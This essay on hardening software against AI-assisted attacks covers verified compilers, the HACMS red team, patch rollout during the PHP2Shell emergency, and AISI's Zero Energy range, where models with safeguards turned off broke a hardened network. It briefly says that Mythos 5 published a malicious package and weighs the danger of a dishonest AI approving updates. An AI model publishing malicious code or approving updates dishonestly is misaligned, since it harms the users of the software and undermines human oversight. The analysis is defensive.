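*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* treats composition as unfinished work. If security depends on several trusted components, somebody has to reason about how they interact, which is especially hard when they run at the same time or when some handle secrets. AI provers will probably help with this, but first somebody has to notice that the interactions need a proof.

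### Tests that verified software withstood

Verified and ordinary compilers can be compared unusually cleanly because they do the same job. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a number summarising their final state. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If two compilers' versions printed 7 and a third printed 9, the third compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

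Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six of the mistranslations came from CompCert's unverified front end. The researchers found none in its verified core, although every other compiler had bugs in the corresponding part. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Csmith then ran for about six processor-years without finding a mistranslation in the new version.

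Csmith's random programs contained no strings, fractions or recursion, and they didn't simulate a deliberate attack. In 2013, a red team hired for DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) gained enough control of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, to crash it or send it anywhere they chose. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers then developed their defences on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the helicopter.

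The engineers didn't verify all the software. They ran seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, and split the old software above it into isolated compartments. They rewrote the most important parts in a safer language. The camera software stayed in a compartment running ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities. Only authenticated commands could reach the separate computer that flies the aircraft.

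In February 2017 the red team attacked again, this time while the helicopter was flying with people on board. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers gave them full control of the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken into it. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't get out of the compartment or affect the safe operation of the helicopter. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacking conference DEF CON and invited attendees to attack it. The attendees also failed, according to Gernot (2021) on the seL4 mailing list.

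Most of these accounts come from people who built or paid for the system, but giving the attackers a position inside it made the test much more demanding than usual. The test also supports Buterin's idea of a small secure core, since the verified kernel kept a break-in to unverified software from spreading. The engineers had excluded radio jamming and assumed that the encryption was sound. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS didn't consider how a series of harmless-looking commands could make an aircraft fail. The human attackers also worked in 2017, without the AI systems that now search for flaws in the unproved parts.

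### Dickson and Omohundro

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to make AI safe through proofs. Much of the criticism concerns whether anyone can prove things about DNA or human bodies, but some of it applies directly to software. Dickson's example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the computer's software wouldn't cause the software to fail. The proof didn't cover short circuits or defective transistors, either of which could have stopped the software. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

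Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design programs to be verifiable, so they do not need a method that can verify every possible program. Critics often object that no such method exists. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026. He conceded that older systems would be vulnerable during the transition, and he listed mainstream encryption among the things a powerful AI might break.

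Events have favoured Omohundro's view of the power of AI provers. The Anthropic and Theorem project went further than he proposed, proving properties of ordinary libraries that nobody had designed for verification. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and expected it to be harder to describe the system and say what it should do. The bugs Fonseca found and the flaws around lean-zip fit that expectation well. Dickson also wanted engineers to keep verifying code, so he and Omohundro disagree less about software than it seems from their argument.

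Dickson's question about the machine has a partial answer. If the proof is about the compiled program, a user can compare a cryptographic hash of the installed file with the hash of the verified file. This doesn't detect a faulty chip or help someone using a website, who can't see which program the server is running.

Another participant in the exchange raised a limit that stronger provers won't remove. Engineers can prove that a program resists attack, but they can't realistically prove that it will never send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, because they would need a description of all the software the program might ever interact with. Hardening needs only the first kind of proof, which makes it a much better use of verification than trying to prove that an AI's actions are harmless.

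### What to ask about a "formally verified" system

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties that somebody proved. The phrase used to carry some information, because a specialist who spent years on a proof was unlikely to waste them on a trivial property, and other specialists reviewed the result. AI can now produce proofs faster than those specialists can review the claims. Anyone who hears the phrase should therefore ask:

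1. Which property did they prove, and for which inputs?
2. Is the proof about the design, the source code or the compiled program, and is that the version in use? Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* warns that code can depart from a verified design. Antithesis sells software testing, but the Fonseca study supports the general point.
3. Which parts have no proof, and do any of them handle data from outside?
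4. What does the proof assume about the processor, the operating system, timing and encryption, and who has tested those assumptions?
5. If several parts have proofs, has anyone proved that each part supplies what the others assume?
6. Has someone independent run the checker, and does the whole set of tools reject a program that is deliberately wrong?

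## Installing the hardened software, and who may order it

A repair or proof applies to one version of a program, and many of the machines attackers find run an older one. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Fifty-nine days later WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, used that flaw to lock computers around the world. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for the health service, had told the trusts to install the patch but had no power to make them.

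### From a released patch to a running program

Suppose the maintainers of a compression library repair a buffer overflow and release a new version. The company behind the clinic's booking program uses the library, so it has to build the new version into its own program and release an update. The clinic's administrator checks that the update doesn't break the link to the patient records, then installs it. The clinic may still be vulnerable until someone restarts the program, because a running program keeps using the old code already loaded into the computer's memory.

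Repairs go through more steps before they reach software built into devices. When the encryption library wolfSSL is repaired, for example, every manufacturer whose devices contain it has to build, test and send out its own update.

Administrators can't always tell whether a patch has taken effect. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026), a guide for people who run websites on the programming language PHP, warns that the usual command for displaying PHP's version can mislead. A fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports version 8.3.6, although the PHP developers' own repaired release is 8.3.36, because Ubuntu adds repairs to the old version and keeps the old number. The command can also report a repaired version while the web server is still running the old code.

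Sometimes the same mistake is in several places on one machine. In October 2026 anyone could work out secret keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Gascón explains that an update to Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, removed the affected entries from its built-in list of trusted issuers. But administrators can set Node.js to also use the operating system's list, which might still contain them. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that weeks later, GitHub's public macOS build machines still accepted the compromised certificates. Repaired tools were available, but GitHub had turned off the updates that would have installed them.

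Releasing a patch also puts unpatched machines in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Anthropic described a convention in May 2026 under which researchers wait around 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details, to give users time to update. That delay protects users much less if a model like Mythos can write an exploit in half an hour.

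It is harder to persuade people to switch to a different, verified program than to install a patch. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections that researchers developed over ten years. Few people use it, partly because programmers would have to rewrite their applications to replace OpenSSL with it. AI could give the verified program the same interface as the old one. It can also avoid the problem by proving properties of the code people already run, as Google's researchers did with Signal's library. Nobody has to install anything if the proof covers the exact version in use.

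### How long installation takes

Browsers get repairs fastest, because their vendors install them without waiting for users to decide. In 2009, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found that 97% of Chrome users had the newest version 21 days after its release, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated itself silently, and other browsers have since adopted much the same method. Since 2023 Google has also released Chrome's security fixes weekly, partly because anyone can read a fix in the browser's public source code before users receive it.

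Servers get updates much more slowly. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* examined about 316,500 WordPress sites that reveal their PHP version. Only about 30% were on a current patch, and over 20% ran PHP 7.4, which its developers stopped supporting in November 2022. The true figures may be somewhat better, because version numbers don't show the fixes that distributors like Ubuntu add to older versions, and owners who hide their version may be more careful. Many owners have a reason to wait, because a new version of PHP can break an old site and the person who built the site may have left.

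Firewalls and remote-access equipment sit between an organisation's network and the internet, so attackers can reach them directly, and updating them can disconnect everyone behind them. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in such equipment during the year. The median repair took 32 days.

Industrial and medical equipment can go years without updates, and good measurements of the delay are scarce. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years, and cited a finding that 53% of connected devices in hospitals had a known critical vulnerability. That figure doesn't measure how long the vulnerabilities had gone unpatched, but it would be lower if the devices were updated quickly.

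Several things hold these machines back:

- Some have no update channel, so a technician has to visit each one with a memory stick or a laptop.
- Some can't stop. A refinery may shut down completely for maintenance only once every four or five years.
- Changes can require new safety tests or certification. The US Food and Drug Administration says it doesn't usually need to review a change that only strengthens a medical device's security, but the manufacturer still has to test it, and a hospital that alters a device itself may lose the manufacturer's support.
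- The vendor may have closed or stopped supporting the product. In 2024 D-Link declined to repair a serious flaw in several discontinued storage boxes and told owners to replace them. A researcher had counted more than 92,000 exposed to the internet.

AI can shorten the testing and could perhaps write a patch for a product its maker has abandoned. But it can do little about a missing update channel or a refinery's maintenance schedule.

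### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released an emergency fix for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) describe in *PHP2Shell* how their security company, Wiz, used AI to find them. PHP runs about 70% of websites, and every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws. The flaws were in PHP itself, so programming a site carefully gave no protection. A successful attacker could run code on the server without logging in.

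Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell before defenders had a patch to install. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions within a day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Some Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

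*PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wiz, reports that the number of vulnerable machines Wiz could see on the internet fell by about 67% within about a week of the announcement. The number of organisations with at least one such machine fell by only 47.9%. Many organisations had evidently dealt with most of their machines and missed a few. If ten organisations each have ten vulnerable machines and repair nine of them, the number of vulnerable machines falls by 90%, but an attacker can still get into all ten organisations.

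Two-thirds in about a week is fast by usual standards for servers. But some owners took machines offline or blocked access from the internet instead of patching, and Wiz can't distinguish those responses from patching. Changes in what Wiz scanned could also have affected the totals. The organisations in its data are probably more attentive to security than the average owner of a small website.

PHP 7.3 and earlier accounted for 8.3% of the exposed vulnerable machines at first and 5.7% five days later, so machines running those versions were leaving that group slightly faster than the rest. Some owners may have used the emergency to retire servers they should have replaced years ago. Others had no official fix to install, because PHP's developers released none for version 8.1 or earlier, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

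The machines that were updated late mostly escaped because the flaws were hard to exploit. The public attack that Wiz studied required several requests in a row to reach the same process on the server, and on a busy site other visitors' requests interfere. One attacker opened 399 connections and left them unfinished to keep the other processes occupied, but the attempts Wiz captured still failed. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had expected attackers to be much quicker.

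Some attacks succeeded. The reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai 2026) include a confirmed break-in to a decoy server and a campaign, discovered on 25 October, that had taken full control of 25 servers. The researchers who discovered the campaign thought the attackers were Chinese and had used AI. One security firm had built a working exploit in less than a day. If it had published its method, the owners who needed a week would probably have been at serious risk.

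Owners also had other emergencies. Gascón lists three from the same week: the eMudhra certificates, a flaw in Node.js, and a flaw in GitLab, which many companies use to store their code. By 25 October 2026, the public catalogue had gained 86,430 vulnerabilities that year, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025. As AI finds more flaws, the people who install patches have more work, as do maintainers.

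### Who may order an installation

The owners of those servers decided for themselves when to act. This is the usual arrangement, and it makes sense because owners know best what an update might break. But owners bear the burden of updating, while some of the harm from not updating falls on other people. An attacker who takes over a neglected router may use it against somebody else, and the router's owner may never notice.

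#### The vendor's automatic update

Vendors can install updates on customers' machines under an agreement the customers accepted earlier. Hosting companies have similar authority over the servers they run. During the PHP emergency, the hosting company DreamHost patched its entire network, so its customers got the fix without doing anything.

The same arrangement can spread a mistake just as fast. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protection software. The software expected 21 values and received 20, so it read past the end of the list. Because it ran inside the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of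 them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but that setting didn't apply to this kind of file. The company also sent the file to everyone at once. If it had first sent the file to one machine in a hundred and waited, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out this particular mistake.

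#### A regulator's deadline

Governments can set a deadline and leave the owner to do the work. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw on a public list of flaws that attackers had already exploited. They normally had two weeks to fix recent ones. In July 2025 CISA gave agencies one day to deal with a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment.

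The order doesn't bind private companies, but many use the list. The security-rating company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others. The list probably explains only part of the difference, because it includes flaws that organisations would have treated as urgent anyway. A median of 174 days is still very slow for fixing flaws that attackers are using.

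The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide free security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Where it makes sense, their products must install those updates automatically unless the user opts out. From September 2026, manufacturers must also report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most of the other duties apply from December 2027, to products that go on sale after that date. The law should therefore prevent the neglect of many future devices, but it does little for old ones. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

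#### Court-approved changes to private machines

A court can let the police change a computer without its owner's consent. Early in 2021, attackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds did not. In April, with a court's permission, the FBI sent each remaining web shell a command to delete itself. It then told the owners it could reach. The FBI did not patch the servers, so those their owners left unpatched were still vulnerable to the original attack.

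In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced a similar operation against PlugX, spyware that hackers working for the Chinese government had used. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a built-in command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested that the command didn't affect anything else on a computer, then used it under nine warrants to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States.

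In both cases a judge approved one narrow action in advance. Installing a patch would have been much riskier, because a patch changes a program the owner relies on and the police don't know how each machine is set up.

#### A program that patches uninvited

Someone has also tried automatic repair without any permission. In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. The programmer had set Welchia to delete itself at the start of 2004.

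Welchia sent out so many test messages to find more machines that it clogged whole networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, infected cash machines at two banks, and disabled the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. Its author had no way to test it on those networks or call it back, and the owners couldn't easily tell a helpful worm from a harmful one.

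A better-written AI could avoid flooding the network, but it would still have to restart machines with no information about what they were doing. A restart that is harmless on an office computer could be dangerous on a hospital monitor.

### Update channels as a single point of failure

The more machines install updates automatically, the more valuable the update channel becomes to an attacker. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, inserted malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network management software. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, so customers' computers accepted it, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A digital signature proves only that an update came from the vendor, so it doesn't rule out tampering inside the vendor's own systems.

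The software that checks updates can have flaws too. Nesbitt describes one in APT, the tool that installs programs on Debian and Ubuntu. If two downloads had the same address after a redirect, APT could mix them up, and an attacker on the network could replace a package after APT had verified it. The attacker's code would then run with full control of the machine. Update tools are very good candidates for hardening because they are fairly small, almost every other repair depends on them, and "install only the file that passed the check" is a short specification.

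Organisations can protect themselves from a bad update by waiting for others to try it first. Pixi, a tool that installs software packages, can refuse releases newer than a chosen date. This also delays urgent repairs, so Pixi lets users exempt security releases that somebody has vetted. That person has to judge quickly whether a release is urgent, safe or a trick. Installing every new release immediately is risky too. Gascón notes that in the week of the PHP emergency, somebody also published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models.

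Requiring a person's approval is another protection. Hex.pm, which distributes packages for the programming language Elixir, can now hold an automated release until a person approves it with a fresh security code, and does so by default for new packages. An AI could write and test a repair and prepare the release, but could not publish it alone. This would have been a useful barrier when Mythos 5 published its malicious package.

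### Whether an AI needs broad authority

Installing most updates takes very little intelligence. A browser's updater downloads a newer version, checks the signature and replaces the old files. It has great authority over the browser but almost no agency. An AI that repairs the browser doesn't need that authority, because it can send its patch to the vendor. One approval by the vendor's staff then covers every user, so even a review that takes several hours is little work per user.

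The attacks seen so far also give little reason to hand AI new powers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warns that AI is making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. On this account, established security practices are not obsolete, but organisations that neglect the basics have less room for error.

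The NCSC's finding may not hold for long, because it covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and many of the attackers used cheap open models rather than the strongest ones. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, warns that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Still, the finding is good evidence that in the autumn of 2026 defenders mostly needed to do familiar things sooner.

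People who favour more authority for AI can use the same finding. Organisations have been advised for decades to patch promptly, and many still don't. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that exploits longstanding weaknesses. The machines most likely to stay vulnerable are those with neither attentive owners nor automatic updates, and voluntary methods have by definition failed on them. On this argument, somebody has to compel those owners to act or do the work without them.

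Speed is the other argument for letting a machine approve patches. If an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit in half an hour, an administrator who approves updates once a week, or who is asleep when the patch comes out, is far too slow. Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing and installing patches, but they also have more patches to test. One release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. At some point people will either approve patches without reading them or let a machine approve them.

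These arguments are easy to run together because "authority" can belong to an institution or to an AI. The table separates the two.

| | People approve each release | An AI approves releases itself |
|---|---|---|
| The institution controls only its own machines | The clinic's AI tests an update, and the administrator installs it | The clinic's AI installs updates overnight |
| The institution controls other people's machines | A vendor's staff approve an update for millions of customers | A vendor's AI sends updates to millions of customers |

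The need to reach neglected machines is a reason to move down the table, to stronger duties on vendors, deadlines for owners or wider powers for courts, all of which can work with people approving each step. The speed of attacks supports moving to the right. Only the bottom right-hand cell combines both moves, and a mistake there could be as large as CrowdStrike's, or worse if the AI was dishonest.

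An organisation can get most of the speed without giving an AI much discretion if people approve a rule in advance instead of approving each update. The clinic's rule might allow any signed security update from the booking program's vendor. The system would install the update on a spare server, check that patients could still make appointments, and then update the main server. If the check failed, it would restore the old version and call the administrator. An ordinary script can do most of this. An AI would be useful for working out whether something subtle had broken. If it could only choose between the old version and the new one, even a badly behaved AI could do only limited harm.

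The rule works less well where a failed update can't easily be undone. An attacker who crashes a power station's controller can try again elsewhere, but the operator has to deal with the consequences. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can, and this is one good reason to agree. The equipment that waits longest for patches is often where a mistaken patch would do the most harm, so the arguments from neglect and from speed apply to rather different machines. A hospital scanner needs a planned repair with somebody present, whereas a hosting company with the right contract can update a neglected website immediately, because the site can usually survive a bad update.

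Abandoned devices are the hardest case. The security writer Sanabria points out that PHP is in 12-year-old routers, storage boxes and the control pages of office equipment. An AI might write patches for them, but there may be no working channel to deliver the patches and no vendor to sign them. A court could authorise someone to break in and install them, which would be a much bigger step than deleting PlugX. Testing on copies of each model would reduce the danger, but the device would still be unsupported, and the next flaw would require another break-in. Having the internet provider replace a cheap router would often be better.

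Owners can protect a device they can't patch by limiting who can reach it. Sanabria considers most of the old equipment low risk as long as it isn't exposed to untrusted networks. A hospital can put its scanner behind a firewall that passes only images to the records system, and an AI could help find the scanner, list the connections it uses and draft the firewall's rules. The hospital already has the authority to do this, but it has to know that the scanner is on its network, and someone has to keep the firewall patched.

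## Judging whether later AI systems become less dangerous

A hospital that patches its servers, installs verified software and puts its old scanner behind a firewall leaves attackers fewer ways in, but an attacker needs only one. How much safer the hospital is depends on how many ways in remain and how good later attackers are at finding them.

### A model of the flaws that remain

In a simple model, meant only as an illustration with invented numbers, a system starts with N flaws. Defenders find each flaw with probability d, then fix a share u of the flaws they find and install the fixes. A later attacker has probability a of finding each remaining flaw and being able to use it.

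A given flaw survives the defenders' work with probability 1 − du, so the attacker can use it with probability a(1 − du). The chance that at least one of the N flaws is usable is therefore

1 − (1 − a(1 − du))^N

If d and u are both 0.95, defenders remove about 90% of the flaws. The table shows what that achieves, along with some variations.

| Flaws at the start (N) | Found by defenders (d) | Fixed and installed (u) | Found by the attacker (a) | Chance of a usable flaw |
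|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 39% |

In the system with 100 flaws, removing nine out of ten barely helps against a strong attacker. The number of flaws the attacker can use falls from about 50 to about five, which is still plenty. The same work helps much more against an attacker who finds only one flaw in 20, cutting the chance of a break-in from 99% to 39%. So patching a large program can protect it well from ordinary criminals but do little against the later AI systems that the proposal is mainly about.

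Finding every flaw doesn't help much either if owners leave 5% of the fixes uninstalled. To cut the chance of a usable flaw remaining to 10%, the share of flaws found and the share of fixes installed both have to reach about 99.9%, and nobody is close to that. In DARPA's contest, the automated systems found about 77% of the planted flaws and patched about 80% of those. At those rates, a system with only ten flaws would have an 88% chance of keeping a usable one, even if its owner installed every patch.

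### Proofs and small cores

Proofs can reduce N itself by ruling out every flaw of a given kind. About two-thirds of the catalogued flaws on Anthropic's dashboard were memory errors. If a proof removed all of those from the system with 100 flaws and defenders patched the rest at the 95% rates, the attacker's chance would fall only from 99% to 81%. Proofs would have to rule out 90 of the 100 flaws to bring the chance down to 39%, so they would have to cover logic errors as well as memory errors.

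But the gain from a proof lasts as attackers improve. If the attacker becomes good enough to find every flaw that defenders missed, the chance of a break-in to a patched system that began with ten flaws rises from 39% to 64%. Improvement doesn't help an attacker find a memory error in code that has none, though it does help with the unproved code around it.

The largest gains come from having less code to defend. If a million-line program has 100 flaws spread evenly through it, a 10,000-line core would have one, and the table gives a 5% chance that an attacker can use that flaw. Real flaws aren't spread evenly, and kernel code is harder to get right than most, but this is still a good argument for Buterin's small secure core. The core works only if it controls what matters. A perfect kernel doesn't protect the clinic's patient records if the booking program above it has permission to read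 them all.

If an attacker has a 39% chance of getting through each of two independent layers of defense, it has about a 15% chance of getting through both. But if both layers use the same vulnerable library, one exploit may be enough to breach both.

Even layers that share no code face the same attacker. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be weak (a = 0.1) or strong (a = 0.9), and each layer starts with ten flaws. The chance of breaking a given layer is then about 35%. If the layers failed independently, the chance of breaking both would be 12%, but it is 18% because an attacker who has broken one layer is probably strong.

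### Whether flaws run out

The model also assumes that the attacker's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the defenders found it. This is too pessimistic if both use the same AI, since the attacker will mostly rediscover flaws that the defenders have already fixed. It is too optimistic if the attacker has a better AI, which may be especially good at finding flaws that the defenders' older one missed.

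Two studies from 2017 estimated how often separate people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a policy research institute, examined more than 200 flaws that a group of exploit writers had kept secret and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The RAND estimate is probably lower because professional exploit writers keep the flaws they expect to stay hidden.

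Low rates of rediscovery make hardening less effective, because a defender who fixes a flaw seldom removes one that an attacker was about to use. But both studies predate the use of AI to search for flaws. The rates should be higher now that many people use the same few models, which fits the growing overlap that Anthropic has seen.

The overlap between two independent searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws are left. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If each search finds 40 flaws and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. The searches have found 60 different flaws, so about 20 remain. If only four are the same, the estimate rises to 400 and more than 300 remain. This method tends to underestimate the total, especially when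 the searches are two runs of one model, because some flaws are much easier to find than others and both searches find the easy ones.

Good data on depletion from 2026 are scarce. Galois reports that Mozilla used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Firefox therefore had many flaws left before that month, but we can't infer from the count how many it has now. If the same models found fewer flaws each month with the same search effort, that would be evidence of depletion. If a new model then pushed the number back up, that would be evidence that the old models had only run out of flaws they could find. Curl may be closer to depletion, since its maintainers have found that most of the Mythos reports they have judged were not vulnerabilities, but curl is just one small program that many people have already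 searched.

At the other extreme are connected devices, whose flaws are far from depleted. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes AI finding flaws across the embedded software in these devices, including those in critical infrastructure. N is therefore high, and the share of unrepaired flaws is also high because many of these devices are the hardest to update.

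Livshits adds that code may have weak "forward security", meaning that it withstands today's models but not next year's. An attacker might also have a private model, more hardware, or insight into where to look. Unlike a real attacker, a defender's automated attacker has to avoid disrupting live systems. New code adds flaws too, and Livshits cites a study in which models produced vulnerable code between 9.8% and 42.1% of the time. Those models are old now, but AI writes far more code than it did then.

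### Whether better AI favours attackers or defenders

In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), extra investment by both attackers and defenders helps attackers at first and helps defenders once investment is high enough.

The model of leftover flaws behaves the same way. Suppose a system has ten flaws, both sides are equally skilled, and owners install every fix. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the chance that the attacker has a usable one is 61%. At 50% each, it rises to 94%, because the attacker finds many flaws that the defender missed. At 99% each, it drops to about 10%, because the defender misses almost none.

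This supports the hope of Mozilla's engineers that defenders can eventually find all the defects. But a good outcome also requires owners to install the fixes. If they install only 95% of them, the chance never falls much below 40%, even when both sides find every defect. The world could therefore pass through the dangerous middle of the curve without reaching the safer end.

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), which models phishing, finding flaws, and the race between patches and exploits. They found that better flaw discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating exploits helped attackers more than automating patches helped defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either. Their models came before AI could do most of this work, but the finding about installation has held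 up.

Timing adds to the difficulty because the two sides don't improve together. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models had already beaten the projections.

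Defenders with early access to the best closed models have a short head start. On 70 cybersecurity tasks, two open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. It is still wider on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, and AISI cautions that open models may not match closed models' more recent jumps as quickly. But organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. That is longer than the head start on individual tasks, so an equally capable open model could arrive before half of organisations had installed a fix that a closed model made possible.

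### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI published a test of how well ordinary good security practice protects against new models. In April, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported, it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because AISI's simulated networks were small and weakly defended. It then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design.

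Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered groups of Windows computers, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and a dedicated computer for administrators. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it has no planted route for the model to find. The model started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the three groups. Its goal was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password belonging to the research group's main administrator, which would give it control of that group.

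Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. Its chief executive said they had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

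Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- Nobody, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
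- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of those differences made it easier to defend than a real network, which would give attackers more ways in. AISI also thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

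Twenty-three successes are strong evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others, since all the runs faced the same set of mistakes. Still, models released within the same year went from no successes to no failures. The layers didn't fail one at a time as models improved, which is what one would expect if the same skill gets an attacker through all of them.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported a more reassuring result for GPT-6 Astra. The model's attacks on simulated networks had an average success rate of 100%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because testers use "hardened" for very different levels of protection. Irregular also found that the model had barely improved at evading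 detection, scoring 52% compared with its predecessor's 51%. Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alarms, so it didn't test the defence against which the new model seems to have improved least.

The test is more discouraging for hardening by careful configuration than for hardening by proof, because AISI didn't build the network out of verified components. Specialists designed and reviewed the network over five months, and the router's settings still had a flaw that nobody intended. But an owner could run such a model against a copy of their own network for $168, fix whatever it finds and run it again. That would be far cheaper than most professional tests, although the owner would have to fix the problems before someone else ran the same model against the real network.

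### Dangers that bypass software flaws

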